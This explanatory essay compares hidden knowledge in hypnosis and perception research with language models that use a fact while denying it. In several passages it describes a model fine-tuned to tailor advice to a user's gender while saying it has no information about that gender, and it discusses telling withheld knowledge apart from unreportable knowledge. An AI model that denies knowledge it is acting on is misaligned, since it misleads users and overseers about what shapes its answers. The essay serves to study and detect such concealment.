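# Whether people and AI systems can express knowledge they cannot report

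## What it means to know something without being able to report it

People sometimes give correct information that they say they do not have. Researchers have described this in hypnotised subjects, people resting their fingers on a Ouija board pointer and patients with brain injuries. Some language models, the programs behind chatbots, show a similar split: a fact shapes their answers, yet when a user asks about it, they output a statement that they have no such information. Researchers disagree about what these cases show, and much of the argument comes from the study of hypnosis. On the dissociation view, hypnosis can separate mental content from what a person can report, while another response can still express it. On the sociocognitive view, hypnotic responses, including reports of hidden knowledge, result from expectations, instructions and the subject's own goals.

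One of the oldest laboratory cases comes from experiments that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow began in December 1883. A modified post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip, and the operator made the pressure slightly heavier and then lighter again, or the reverse. The subject had to say which, and rate his confidence from 0 to 3. *On Small Differences in Sensation* (Peirce and Jastrow, 1885) explains that 0 meant "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". Peirce gave that rating 706 times and was wrong on 270 of those trials, more than six standard deviations below the roughly 353 errors expected from random guessing. Jastrow, with the same weights, gave it 1,123 times and was wrong on 340. So the two men were right 62% and 70% of the time when they felt they had nothing to go on.

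They cautioned that a zero meant only that the subject noticed no sensation while attending as closely as he conveniently could, not that he had none. They also noted that in the later runs Jastrow had unknowingly begun counting how many trials of each kind had gone by. Each shuffled pack that set the order held twelve cards of one colour and thirteen of the other, so the count gave him some information about the remaining trials. This information also guided his answers without his reporting it, though it did not come from his finger.

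In a second case, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give advice that suits a female user and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks, its reply begins "I have no information about your gender". On two-option questions where the right answer depends on gender, the model does about as well as the original model does when its prompt states the user's gender.

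Each case compares a direct report with an indirect measure of the same knowledge. A direct report is the answer a subject, whether a person or a model, gives when asked whether it knows something or what it knows. An indirect measure is any other sign of that knowledge, such as an involuntary movement, a forced choice, later behaviour or a reading of a model's internal states. In a forced choice, the subject must pick one of the given answers, even when it feels like a guess. A dissociation is a case where an indirect measure shows knowledge that direct report does not.

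Fields differ in what they call a direct measure. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, count a forced choice as direct because it asks about the stimulus itself. When the puzzle is that a subject disclaims knowledge, a forced guess is better classed as indirect, since the subject can guess without claiming to know anything. Under either usage, their requirement that the two measures concern the same feature still holds. They borrow an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which someone must say whether a briefly flashed figure was a square or a diamond. That person may learn to watch one spot on the screen for flicker, and so answer correctly without ever seeing the shape. They would then give different answers to questions about the shape and about the flicker, and both answers would be truthful. Similarly, a model that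 denies knowing a user's name while tailoring its advice to her gender shows no dissociation, because name and gender are different features.

### Four reasons for a missing report

A subject may say "I don't know" for several reasons. It may lack the knowledge. It may have the knowledge in a form it cannot use to answer questions. It may have some evidence, but less than it needs before it will say yes. Psychologists call that required amount the criterion, and a strict criterion hides knowledge the subject has. Or the subject may know the answer and withhold it. These possibilities predict different results, at least in clear cases.

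| Why the report is missing | Forced choice | Incentive to be honest | Indirect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is absent | Chance | No change | No effect |
| Present but closed to report | Above chance if the choice can draw on the knowledge, otherwise chance | No change | Clear effect, if the measure reaches the knowledge |
| Present but too weak to pass the criterion | Above chance, by an amount that the subject's yes and no answers predict | Little change, since the subject is already honest | Effect in proportion to the weak evidence |
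| Withheld | Whatever the subject chooses to show, even a score below chance | The report appears, with few errors | Clear effect, if the subject cannot control the measure |

The predictions about honesty follow from what each reason means, but testing them requires care because a reward for saying yes is not a reward for honesty. If an experimenter pays for every correct yes and charges nothing for a wrong one, subjects will say yes more often whether they have weak evidence or none. The experimenter can distinguish these cases only by the share of additional yeses that are correct. If an incentive doesn't change a subject's answers, that is only weak evidence that the subject was hiding nothing, because the subject may have a stronger reason to stay silent than the incentive gives them to speak.

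A below-chance score that is well below what bad luck would explain is evidence that the subject knows the right answers, because avoiding them consistently requires being able to identify them. It is also evidence of concealment, unless the subject has mixed up the response keys.

A subject who lacks the knowledge can seem to have it but be unable to report it if the answer leaks in from elsewhere. Jastrow's card-counting was one such leak. A questioner who knows the answer could also leak it by touching, prompting or merely watching the subject. A positive result on an indirect measure therefore shows that the information influenced the response, but the experimenter still has to show where it came from.

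Incentives for honesty are hard to apply to language models. Promising a reward in the prompt just adds more text to the model's input, and training a model by rewarding it for admitting what it knows changes the system being tested.

The hardest distinction to make is between knowledge that is inaccessible to report and knowledge that is too weak to report. In both cases, someone can sincerely deny knowing something and still guess it well. For example, some people identify a target more often than chance while claiming not to have perceived it. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* describes them as people who do not know that they know, but that description fits either case, and telling the two apart takes some arithmetic.

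### The criterion, and how to measure around it

Signal detection theory separates how well a subject can tell two situations apart from how ready the subject is to say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. On every trial the subject has some amount of evidence: how loud a tone seems, how familiar a word feels. The amount varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same, so trials with the information form one bell curve and trials without it form another, usually overlapping, curve. The subject says yes whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. A yes when the information was there is a hit; a yes when it was not is a false alarm. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, measures sensitivity:

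d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A d' of zero means the subject cannot tell the two situations apart.

A subject might say yes on 16% of trials with the information and on 2% of trials without it. The z values for these rates are about −0.99 and −2.05, so d', their difference, is about 1.06. If we only counted yes answers, this subject would look almost ignorant, because they wrongly say no on 84% of the trials with the information.

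Suppose we now offer the same subject two alternatives, one of which contains the information, and ask which one does. The subject no longer needs a criterion and can pick the alternative with more evidence. The difference in evidence averages d' and has a standard deviation of √2, because it combines two independent sources of noise. The expected proportion correct is therefore Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. For this subject that is Φ(0.75), or about 77%.

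The calculation produces both the string of noes and the 77% from one source of evidence and a subject who is cautious about saying yes. It doesn't require a hidden store of knowledge, though someone who saw only those results might well infer one. If the subject moved the criterion to the midpoint between the two curves, they would say yes on about 70% of trials with the information and 30% without it, while knowing as much as before.

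Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that patients with blindsight, who can guess at things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, have faint conscious vision that they decline to call seeing. He notes that asking people to choose between two time intervals almost eliminates response bias, because they pick whichever interval gave the stronger stimulation. They can do this even if they would judge each interval on its own to be empty. The dispute is old. In 1898, Boris Sidis showed people characters from so far away that they complained they could not see them, yet they guessed well above chance. He took this as a sign of a second self beneath the waking one. Later critics could explain the result without a second self, because people might have seen the characters dimly but applied a strict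 criterion for saying they saw them.

People's criteria can change for reasons that have little to do with what they know. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which juries required less evidence to convict when the sentence was lenient, and they suggest that people may seem slow to perceive swear words because a false alarm would embarrass them. They also point out that hypnosis sometimes improves recall while increasing false memories, as we would expect if it only made people more willing to say they remember.

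Peirce and Jastrow recorded a shift of this sort without having the theory to explain it. When Jastrow worked with differences of 15, 30 and 60 grams, he marked his confidence as zero on 57% of trials. With differences of 5, 10 and 20 grams, the figure rose to 93%, although by their estimate his judgment had become more accurate. They attributed the change to the feel of the 60-gram difference no longer being fresh in his memory. When he marked zero, he was still right about two-thirds of the time.

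Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, showed healthy volunteers a faint tilted bar or nothing, and a tenth of a second later applied a magnetic pulse to the back of the head to disrupt vision. The volunteers said whether they had seen anything and then had to choose which way the bar leaned. In three experiments, they chose correctly more often than chance even after saying "no", a pattern that earlier studies had called unconscious vision. But when Lloyd and colleagues converted both kinds of answer to d', a measure of sensitivity, the gap between them disappeared. The volunteers' criterion for saying "yes" was enough to explain the apparent dissociation, although the first experiment had only ten volunteers, three of them the experimenters, and could have missed a small real gap.

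The method treats d' as independent of the criterion, which holds only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal width is often doubtful and can be tested with graded ratings but not with yes/no answers alone. In the worked example, a wider curve for trials with the information would change the predicted 77%, and a researcher could mistake the discrepancy for hidden knowledge.

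With that allowance, a strict criterion alone cannot explain a forced-choice d' well above the yes/no d'. However, *Unconscious processing under interocular suppression* notes that this type of comparison counts as evidence only if the direct measure is at least as sensitive to conscious perception as the indirect one.

Researchers agree on the scores but disagree about what they mean. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps, one that treats any d' above zero in a forced choice as a sign of awareness, and another that treats the same score as evidence of unconscious perception if the subject reports having seen nothing. This disagreement matters less for the question of what a subject can report than for theories of consciousness, because a person may be dimly aware of something and still sincerely say they didn't see it.

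### Where a language model's denial comes from

A language model is a large network of arithmetic operations that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program then samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token. The model produces all its answers this way, including statements about what it knows.

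The network turns incoming text into output probabilities by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in successive layers. If information affects the output, the activations must carry it. Cywiński and colleagues give this as their reason for searching the activations for what the text leaves out.

Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, or weights. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to make similar responses more probable. These examples can teach a manner, a skill or a stock phrase. The gender model's fine-tuning data contained 500 questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited one gender, plus examples that taught it not to disclose the gender. None of the data stated the gender outright. The advice trained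 the model to use the fact, the other examples trained it to deny the fact, and nothing in the procedure required the two behaviours to be consistent.

When a person says "I don't know", listeners usually assume that the person has tried and failed to recall the answer. A model may produce the same words because fine-tuning made them the likely response to that kind of question, whatever its activations contain. It might also have learned to make its denials depend on what information it has available, but the wording would be the same in both cases. This makes it harder to distinguish knowledge that a model cannot report from knowledge it is withholding than it is with a person. Withholding implies that the model could have answered but something steered it away, and the denial does not show whether that happened.

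Sampling can also hide information, much as a strict criterion does. Suppose a model is asked whether the user is a woman and gives "no" a probability of 60% and "yes" 40%. At temperature zero, the program will print "no" every time. A researcher can read the 40% directly but, as with a human subject's "yes" answers, must compare it with the result when the model has no information about the user. If the probability of "yes" is still 40%, the figure is no evidence that the model is using information about the user. If it falls to 5%, the information is affecting the output, even though the printed answer is "no" in both cases.

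## The case that hypnosis splits off knowledge which another response can express

In hypnosis, one person suggests changes in another's sensations, memories or movements, for example that an arm has gone numb. The dissociation view of its effects goes back to nineteenth-century work with patients. In the 1880s the French psychologist Pierre Janet used automatic writing, in which people write without being aware of what they write, to look for causes of illness that his patients could not state.

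William James turned this into a general claim in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He wrote that skin a person reports as numb has normal sensitivity if one questions a "secondary" consciousness that answers through writing or hand movements. Bitter (2010), in *The Dissociation of Consciousness*, recounts James's case of a man who was writing automatically with a hand that had no feeling. When James pricked the hand hard, the man gave no sign of noticing, but he wrote that James was hurting the hand. James concluded that some people's consciousness may be "split into parts which coexist but mutually ignore each other". His evidence that the man felt nothing was that the man stayed calm, which someone playing along could also have done.

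Alfred Binet published experiments of this kind in the same year. He asked a subject with a numb hand to think of the number three. If the hand held a pen, it wrote a 3. If Binet had earlier shaken the fingers several times, a finger rose three times, and if the hand held a grip-strength gauge, it squeezed three times. Bitter cites this to show that automatic answers are not reflexes, since one idea produced three different movements. But the subject knew the number, having been asked to think of it, and apparently didn't notice the movement. The experiment is therefore better evidence for flexible action without awareness than for hidden knowledge.

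### Hilgard's theory of separate control systems

The Stanford psychologist Ernest Hilgard revived these ideas in the 1970s. In *Neodissociation theory of multiple cognitive control systems*, Hilgard (1976) points out that people are always doing more than one thing at a time and are never conscious of all of it. A driver can steer through traffic while holding a conversation and afterwards remember only the conversation. Hilgard proposed that separate control systems run such activities and compete. The strongest system at any moment governs behaviour, unless an executive system overrides it.

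He used this arrangement to explain hypnotic pain relief. After a suggestion of numbness, the nervous system still registers the painful stimulus, but what Hilgard called an "amnesic-like barrier" keeps that information from the part of the person that answers ordinary questions. The person therefore says, truthfully, that nothing hurts. The information passes directly into memory, where a different response can draw on it. On Hilgard's account, the pain may never have reached awareness, unlike an experience that a person has and later forgets.

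The barrier also blocks information in only one direction. A subject's hidden report can cover what the hypnotised person has been saying and feeling, but the hypnotised person knows nothing about the hidden report. James's phrase about parts that ignore each other therefore only partly fits Hilgard's account.

The theory specifies which responses can reach the information, but not how a few sentences from a hypnotist could cut off the others. Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Scientific Theories of Hypnosis* mentions a later complaint by the psychologists Woody and Sadler that neither the barrier nor the hidden observer fits well with cognitive or physiological models. The effect could still be real even if the explanation is poor, and Hilgard's case rests mainly on his experiments.

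### The hidden observer experiments

Hilgard's group worked with highly hypnotisable people, meaning those who respond to most of the suggestions on a standard scale. In a typical session, the hypnotist suggested that the subject's arm would feel no pain and then put it in ice water. Most subjects reported little or no pain and looked relaxed. Knox, Morgan and Hilgard (1974) used ischaemic pain, the ache of muscles whose blood supply has been cut off. Hilgard, Morgan and Macdonald (1975) used ice water and collected second reports through automatic key pressing and automatic talking, which subjects were meant to produce without awareness.

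To obtain a spoken hidden report, Hilgard told the subject that when he placed his hand on the subject's right shoulder, a part of the subject that was aware of everything would give its own rating of the pain. He called this part the hidden observer. A caption in a Macmillan psychology textbook describes the version with a key, in which a woman who had shown no pain with her arm in an ice bath was asked to press the key if some part of her felt the pain, and she pressed it. In both versions, the experimenter introduced the idea of a separate part before the subject reported having one.

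Subjects rated the pain as slight or absent in ordinary speech, but by the hidden route they rated it nearly as high as people who were awake and unhypnotised did. According to Bitter, the hidden ratings were a little lower than waking ones and matched those of people who were only relaxed. Subjects also said the hidden part was not distressed. "It looks at what is, and doesn't judge it," one explained afterwards.

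That combination is plausible because pain has separable components. One carries the location, intensity and quality of the sensation, and another makes it unpleasant. Patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can describe a harmful stimulus accurately while laughing at it. Hilgard (1974) reached a similar division from heart-rate measurements in ice water. He called the results moderately confusing, and to explain them he assumed that hypnosis left the sensory information largely intact even when subjects felt no pain. But heart rate can respond to cold without the person knowing anything about it, so this supports only the first step in his theory, that the body continues to register the stimulus.

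Few people show the effect. According to figures Bitter takes from Hilgard's later work, about 40% of highly hypnotisable people give a hidden report. Highly hypnotisable people make up 10% to 15% of the population, so that is 4% to 6% of everyone. Defenders of the view can accept this, since they claim only that a split is possible in some people. But they then need to explain why most highly hypnotisable people who lose their pain through the same suggestion give no hidden report of it.

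### Whether the subjects were acting

Hilgard knew that subjects might be trying to please him. Subjects can infer what response an experimenter expects from cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. To test for the influence of these cues, psychologists use simulators. A second experimenter asks people who respond poorly to hypnosis to behave as they think a hypnotised person would, and the hypnotist does not know which subjects are simulating. If simulators behave like the hypnotised subjects, the cues in the experiment are enough to produce the behaviour.

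In experiments with strong cues, Hilgard and colleagues found in 1978 that about half of the real subjects and 75% of the simulators gave hidden reports, so the cues were plainly enough to produce them. When Nogrady and colleagues weakened the cues in 1983, the rate among real subjects fell only to its usual level, while none of the simulators produced a hidden observer. Bitter takes this contrast as evidence that something besides the cues influenced the real subjects. This is reasonable evidence, but simulators are chosen for being poor hypnotic subjects, so they differ from real subjects in more than their instructions. People who respond readily to suggestion may also pick up fainter cues.

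The ordinary denials of pain look sincere. When experimenters pressed for honesty after a session, simulators admitted that the ice water had hurt, while real subjects maintained that it had not. Kinnunen, Zamansky and Block (1994) measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while people gave reports that were supposed to be honest. Of the real subjects, 89% met the researchers' criterion for truthfulness, against 35% of simulators. Real subjects also volunteered that they had occasionally felt some pain, which simulators tended not to mention. Skin conductance is an imperfect lie detector, but the three results agree, and people also choose hypnosis for dental work and childbirth, where they have less reason to pretend.

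Even if a subject's denial is sincere, the hidden report may be a guess unless it contains information the subject could not have worked out. Anyone who has put a hand in ice water knows roughly how much it hurts, and subjects in the original experiments had already felt the same stimulus in earlier sessions. Zamansky and Bartis (1985) obtained accurate hidden reports from people without such earlier exposure. Hilgard also described subjects who received varying patterns of stimulation and whose hidden reports afterwards gave the location, duration, intensity and quality of the pain, details they could not have guessed from general experience.

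Bitter raises the possibility that attention instead switches back and forth. The touch on the shoulder might interrupt the numbness, so that the subject feels the pain for as long as the hidden report lasts. Accurate reports given after the stimulation has ended count against the simplest form of this idea, because there is no longer any pain to feel and the details must come from memory. Subjects might still have felt brief moments of pain during the stimulation and lost track of them. That alternative matters a great deal for whether one person can have two streams of consciousness, but less for whether the person stored information that an ordinary report left out.

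### Forgetting on instruction

The dissociation view has a firmer basis in posthypnotic amnesia than in pain studies, because researchers can check every answer about memory but cannot check a pain rating against the pain itself. The hypnotist suggests that the subject, after waking, will forget what happened under hypnosis until given a prearranged cue, such as "Now you can remember everything!"

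Kihlstrom (2021), in *Recognition in Posthypnotic Amnesia, Revisited*, tested 16 students who had scored very high on two hypnotisability scales and shown reversible amnesia on both. Under hypnosis, they studied a list of 16 words until they could recite it perfectly twice in a row. Kihlstrom then told them that they would not be able to remember learning any words. After waking, they recalled 3% of the list. After a cue to reverse the amnesia, they recalled virtually all of it. In a second experiment, 24 students learned two such lists, recalled 7% to 8% of the words during the amnesia, and recalled 91% to 97% after the cue. Students who had learned the lists without hypnosis recalled 90% to 96% on that last test.

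During the amnesia, the forgotten words continued to influence other responses. Some of the evidence comes from free association, in which people hear a word and say the first thing that comes to mind. In 1965 Williamsen, Johnson and Eriksen found that subjects who could recall few words from a list still produced those words as associations as often as people with no amnesia. In 1980 Kihlstrom found that amnesic subjects produced the words more often than people who had never learned them. This showed that the effect was priming, in which a recent encounter with a word makes it come to mind more readily. *Posthypnotic amnesia* (Kihlstrom, 2024) adds that forgotten material is quicker to relearn and can interfere with memory for other material.

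Priming is useful evidence here because people are not thought to control it consciously, but the wording of the suggestion can affect it. When Spanos, Radtke and Dubreuil repeated Kihlstrom's procedure in 1982 with his exact suggestion, they found the same priming. When they instead told subjects that they would be unable to recall or even think of the words, priming fell significantly in the most suggestible subjects. The broader suggestion may have blocked more knowledge, but the result fits equally well with subjects holding back whatever they understood the hypnotist to have ruled out.

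Researchers can use recognition tests to compare sensitivity, or d'. Kihlstrom's first group saw 64 words, including the 16 they had learned, and rated how sure they were that each was old or new. He used three criteria for counting a rating as a "yes": strict, moderate and liberal.

| Criterion for counting a "yes" | d' of amnesic subjects | d' of subjects without hypnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (certain the word is old) | 0.51 | 7.43 |
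| Moderate | 0.81 | perfect score, no change |
| Liberal | 0.72 | perfect score, no change |

People given the suggestion had a far lower d' than the comparison group at every setting. If the suggestion had only made them reluctant to say yes, their criterion should have moved while their d' stayed near the comparison group's. So a strict criterion cannot by itself explain this amnesia, although it was enough to explain the apparent blindsight in the experiments by Lloyd and colleagues. The subjects' d' was still above zero, so they had some ability to pick out words they said they did not remember.

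Kihlstrom thinks the amnesic subjects were relying on a sense of familiarity. In the second experiment, they could often tell that a word was old but had trouble saying which of the two lists it came from, as one would expect if the word felt familiar but they did not remember learning it. The recognition test therefore shows only that they had access to a faint trace of the list. They could not recall the full memory until the cue restored it.

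Defenders of the view disagree about whether the mind retrieves the forgotten memory. Kihlstrom treats hypnotic amnesia as a failure of retrieval. Smith, Oakley and Morton (2013), in *Increased response time of primed associates following an "episodic" hypnotic amnesia suggestion*, argue that the mind retrieves the memory and then keeps it from consciousness. They asked 15 highly suggestible students to produce word associations to a list of nouns, suggested that they would forget the task and the words they had produced, and then gave them the same nouns again. If the earlier episode had been unavailable, priming should have made the second round faster, but the students were on average half a second slower. Smith and colleagues attribute the delay to the students finding their earlier answer, rejecting it and producing another, all outside awareness.

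Smith and colleagues recognise that people who deliberately avoid repeating themselves would also slow down, and they included a group of unhypnotised students who were told to avoid repetition. The delay shows that the earlier answers affected the later ones, but not whether the students were aware of avoiding repetition.

### Why recovery on a cue matters

The recovery of the words is the best evidence that they were in memory throughout. People who could not recall the list can do so after the hypnotist says "Now you can remember everything!" That sentence contains none of the words, and nothing else happens in between that could have taught them the list. Kihlstrom points out that the hypnotist does not have to hypnotise them again, so their recall does not depend on being back in the condition in which they learned the words.

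Most indirect measures offer no such confirmation. Peirce and Jastrow guessed correctly about weights they could not consciously tell apart, but neither later came to feel the difference. In a hidden observer experiment, the experimenter gets the second report by asking a different, specially framed kind of question. In posthypnotic amnesia, however, the direct report itself changes, and the researcher can score it against a list.

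Kihlstrom's 2021 experiments have a small flaw in this respect. Subjects took the recognition test before the cue, so they had just seen all the missing words again. The test mixed those words with three times as many others, though, and subjects could not distinguish them well during the amnesia. Seeing the words again might have helped recall a little, but subjects could not have learned from it which 16 to recite.

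A much larger experiment avoided the problem. In 1980 Kihlstrom, Evans and colleagues gave 488 students a tape-recorded hypnosis session and suggested that they would forget it. The students wrote down what they remembered twice before the cue and once after it, without seeing a list of what had happened. Of the 189 who were highly hypnotisable, 102 recalled no more than three of the nine critical events on the first test. More than half of those 102 still recalled no more than three on the second test, and their recall rose clearly after the cue. Even then, highly hypnotisable students who had been amnesic recalled an average of 4.9 events, against 6.4 for those who had not. The researchers suggest that some of the amnesia may have persisted, but some of those students may also have remembered less to begin with.

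Brain imaging also gives this view limited support. The review *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis* links the amnesia to lower activity in temporal areas involved in long-term memory and higher activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, which might reflect an active effort to hinder retrieval. But someone deliberately suppressing the memory might show a similar pattern.

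Recovery therefore shows that the subject still had the knowledge, but not whether they were unable or unwilling to report it. Kihlstrom and colleagues note that researchers on both sides already accepted that the memories stay in storage, so the dispute is about why subjects do not report them.

### Where the two views expect different results

An appeal for honesty should distinguish subjects who are withholding what they remember from those who cannot recall it, and Kihlstrom and colleagues included one in their experiment. Before the second recall test, they reminded some students that this was a scientific study and that it was vital to write down everything they remembered. They told a second group to try harder and a third to list events in order, while a fourth simply took the test again.

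Among the highly hypnotisable students with amnesia, the amnesia broke down in 13 of the 25 (52%) who heard the appeal to honesty and in 9 of the 22 (41%) who only took the test again, a difference well within chance. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that the appeal makes no difference. The appeal was also mild. Students heard it from a tape in a room of up to 33 people, and they had no stake in the answer.

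Stronger pressure to be honest had mixed results. In a 1966 experiment by Bowers, a different experimenter interviewed subjects under an emphatic demand for honesty, with the amnesia suggestion still in force. All of the simulators and half of the hypnotised subjects stopped showing amnesia. Coe and colleagues later found that lie-detector tests or strong honesty demands affected hypnotisable people who said they were controlling their forgetting, but not those who experienced it as involuntary. Kihlstrom and colleagues concluded that each view is right about some subjects. The dissociation view therefore doesn't explain a good share of the people who seem amnesic, but it can still explain those whose reports do not change when their reasons for silence do.

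Hypnotised subjects should also differ from simulators on tests where the expected response is unclear. Simulators told to forget a list usually conclude that they should fail to recognise it too. Kihlstrom cites several studies in which simulators scored below chance on recognition, which requires knowing the right answers. Real subjects recognised more than they recalled, as people with ordinary memory failures do. This pattern is harder to explain as obedience to the hypnotist, because the obvious way to obey would be to do badly on both tests. However, subjects who complied half-heartedly and let some recognition through could produce the same pattern.

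The sharpest disagreement concerns the hidden observer. If a barrier separates stored information from ordinary report, a response that gets past it should follow the stimulus. The hidden pain rating should rise when the experimenter secretly makes the pain worse and fall when he eases it, even if he has led the subject to expect the reverse. If the subject is instead reporting what they believe a hidden part is supposed to say, the rating should change with the description of that part, even when the ice water stays the same. Nicholas Spanos and other critics set out to test this second prediction by changing the description.

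## The case that the questioner creates the hidden knowledge

Spanos and Hewitt (1980) gave highly hypnotisable people a suggestion of numbness, exposed them to a painful stimulus and asked for two pain ratings, an ordinary one and one from a hidden part. They told some subjects, much as Hilgard had, that the hidden part would be more aware of what the body was feeling. They told others that it would be less aware because it lay so deep. Subjects who expected a more aware hidden part gave hidden ratings above their ordinary ones, and those who expected a less aware part gave lower hidden ratings.

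Hilgard's theory does not predict the lower ratings. If a barrier keeps pain out of ordinary reports, whatever is behind the barrier should contain at least as much information about the pain as those reports do. The ratings instead followed the experimenters' description, as the sociocognitive view predicts.

Spanos, Gwynn and Stam (1983) tested a possible objection, that Spanos and Hewitt had pushed the ratings away from their natural level while Hilgard's wording let the true level through. They asked highly hypnotisable subjects for a hidden rating without hinting whether it would be higher or lower. The hidden and ordinary ratings were about the same. They diverged only after the experimenters suggested a direction, and the hidden ratings moved in whichever direction was suggested. By this standard, Hilgard's own instruction was not neutral, because he described a part that was aware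 of everything, and a subject who has just reported no pain can infer that such a part should report some.

These experiments were small, so finding no difference under the neutral wording is weak evidence that nothing was hidden. They also don't explain how some of Hilgard's subjects could describe the location and duration of varying stimulation. But they make it hard to treat a high hidden rating on its own as a measure of stored pain.

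Spanos, Radtke and Bertrand (1984) extended the method to posthypnotic amnesia, where they could check the answers. They told highly hypnotisable subjects who were failing to recall a word list that one hidden part of them remembered the concrete words and another remembered the abstract ones. The subjects then produced the concrete words when the experimenter addressed the first part and the abstract words when he addressed the second. Their memories were very unlikely to have been divided that way before anyone mentioned it. The questioner therefore created the two hidden parts, but the subjects already knew the words, which were on the list.

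In *Hypnotic behavior*, Spanos (1986) attributed results like these to a voluntary response strategy. On his account, subjects do what they think a good hypnotic subject does, including forgetting, feeling no pain and reporting from a hidden part. He contrasted this with the traditional view that such subjects have lost conscious control over their behaviour.

### Subjects who want the experiment to work

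Martin Orne, a psychiatrist and psychologist who studied hypnosis, partly explained why people go to such lengths by observing people who were not hypnotised. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), he describes asking some acquaintances to do him a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, typically asked "Where?" when given the same request.

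Orne's group then looked for a task so pointless that waking subjects would refuse it. One task was adding pairs of neighbouring digits on sheets that each required 224 additions. The experimenter handed over some 2,000 sheets, took away the subject's watch and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the subject did. In another version, subjects finished a sheet and picked up a card with instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. Every card had the same instructions, yet people kept going for several hours. Afterwards they explained the task as a test of endurance or something similar. Orne calls this work highly informal, with three or four subjects in each group, but nobody came close to refusing.

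Orne concluded that most volunteers want to be good subjects and help the study succeed, so they look for its hypothesis. The cues that reveal the hypothesis, called demand characteristics, include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. Orne remarks that if a test is given before and after a treatment, even the dullest student knows that the second result should be different. A hidden observer session has this structure, because the subject rates the pain, hears about a hidden part and rates the pain again.

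Subjects can respond to such cues without lying. In one of Orne's earlier studies, an effect appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Their grasp of the hypothesis predicted their performance better than their own account of what they had done. After long interviews, Orne concluded that the response was not merely conscious compliance. This weakens the evidence from lie detection and appeals for honesty. These methods can rule out deliberate faking, but a sincere person's experience or report may still have been shaped by what the situation seemed to call for.

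Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious. Once students notice what an experimenter is hoping for, they may try especially hard to be honest. Hypnosis researchers have little chance to be subtle, however. *Demand characteristics in psychological research*, from Hypnosis and Suggestion, notes that subjects given a suggestion of pain relief know exactly what result to produce.

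Asking subjects afterwards what they had guessed about the experiment is unreliable because of what Orne called a "pact of ignorance". Subjects know that guessing too much may disqualify their data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose a subject.

### What simulators can show

Orne asked people to pretend to be hypnotised so that he could test how much such cues could explain. Orne (1971) reports in *The simulation of hypnosis* that the method failed at first, when these simulators performed for a hypnotist who knew they were faking. They smiled with embarrassment, broke off and asked "Am I doing all right?" They became convincing once a second investigator, who did not know who was faking, took over as hypnotist. Orne had expected to spot them easily, but at first neither he nor other experienced hypnotists could reliably tell them from hypnotised people. He noticed a dozen blatant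 mistakes by the simulators while watching them fool his colleagues, but missed such mistakes when he acted as hypnotist again.

Simulators get no coaching, but they are told that the hypnotist will stop the session if he catches them faking, so they know they are succeeding as long as he continues. They tolerated painful stimuli without flinching, so a calm expression during an ice-water test is poor evidence that someone feels no pain.

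The design depends on choosing simulators who cannot be hypnotised. Orne required them to score below 4 on two standard scales, then attend two more sessions, preferably with different hypnotists, who made a serious effort to hypnotise them. Highly hypnotisable people were unusable as simulators because they had great difficulty telling whether they were faking hypnosis as instructed or actually entering it.

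Orne insisted that when simulators behave like real subjects, the only legitimate conclusion is that the procedure cannot show whether the cues produced the real subjects' behaviour. Sceptics had instead taken a match as proof that hypnosis was no different from faking, and believers had taken it as proof that the simulators had been hypnotised. Likewise, because simulators gave hidden reports in Hilgard's own 1978 experiment, his procedure could not have revealed whether his real subjects were playing a part, but this does not show that they were.

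Differences between the groups are more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. Hypnosis and Suggestion attributes any such difference to hypnotic susceptibility. Orne was more cautious, because simulators have also been told to fake. For example, they answer "I don't know" more often when a question is ambiguous, perhaps because they fear giving themselves away.

In source amnesia, people cannot recall what happened under hypnosis but correctly answer questions using facts they learned during it. Orne lists this among the few behaviours that separate real subjects from simulators. Like the recognition scores of amnesic subjects, it is a problem for the claim that subjects merely act out what they expect. However, someone with an unusual idea of amnesia might also behave this way.

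Researchers have also tested whether hypnotic behaviour continues once the audience has gone. The Skeptic's *From the archives* describes 13 people given a suggestion to scratch their ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". All did so in the session. When the hypnotist acted as if the experiment had ended and used the word in conversation, nine did not scratch. Seven of those nine started again once he hinted that the experiment was still going on. Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968) got a different result when they suggested that subjects touch their hair whenever they heard "experiment" over the next 48 hours. A secretary used the word as subjects left and again when they came back the next day. The most hypnotisable subjects responded to her as readily as to the hypnotist, while no subject who was faking hypnosis responded to her on both days. So performing for an audience explains much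 of this behaviour but probably not all of it.

Pain studies suggest a similar mixture. McGlashan, Evans and Orne compared hypnotic numbness with a placebo that subjects had good reason to believe in. They concluded that hypnotic pain relief has two components, one due to the placebo effect and the other due to a change in perception found only in deep hypnosis. Sociocognitive theorists can accept that people really feel less pain, since expectation and attention both affect it, but they have more trouble explaining a component that an equally plausible placebo did not reproduce.

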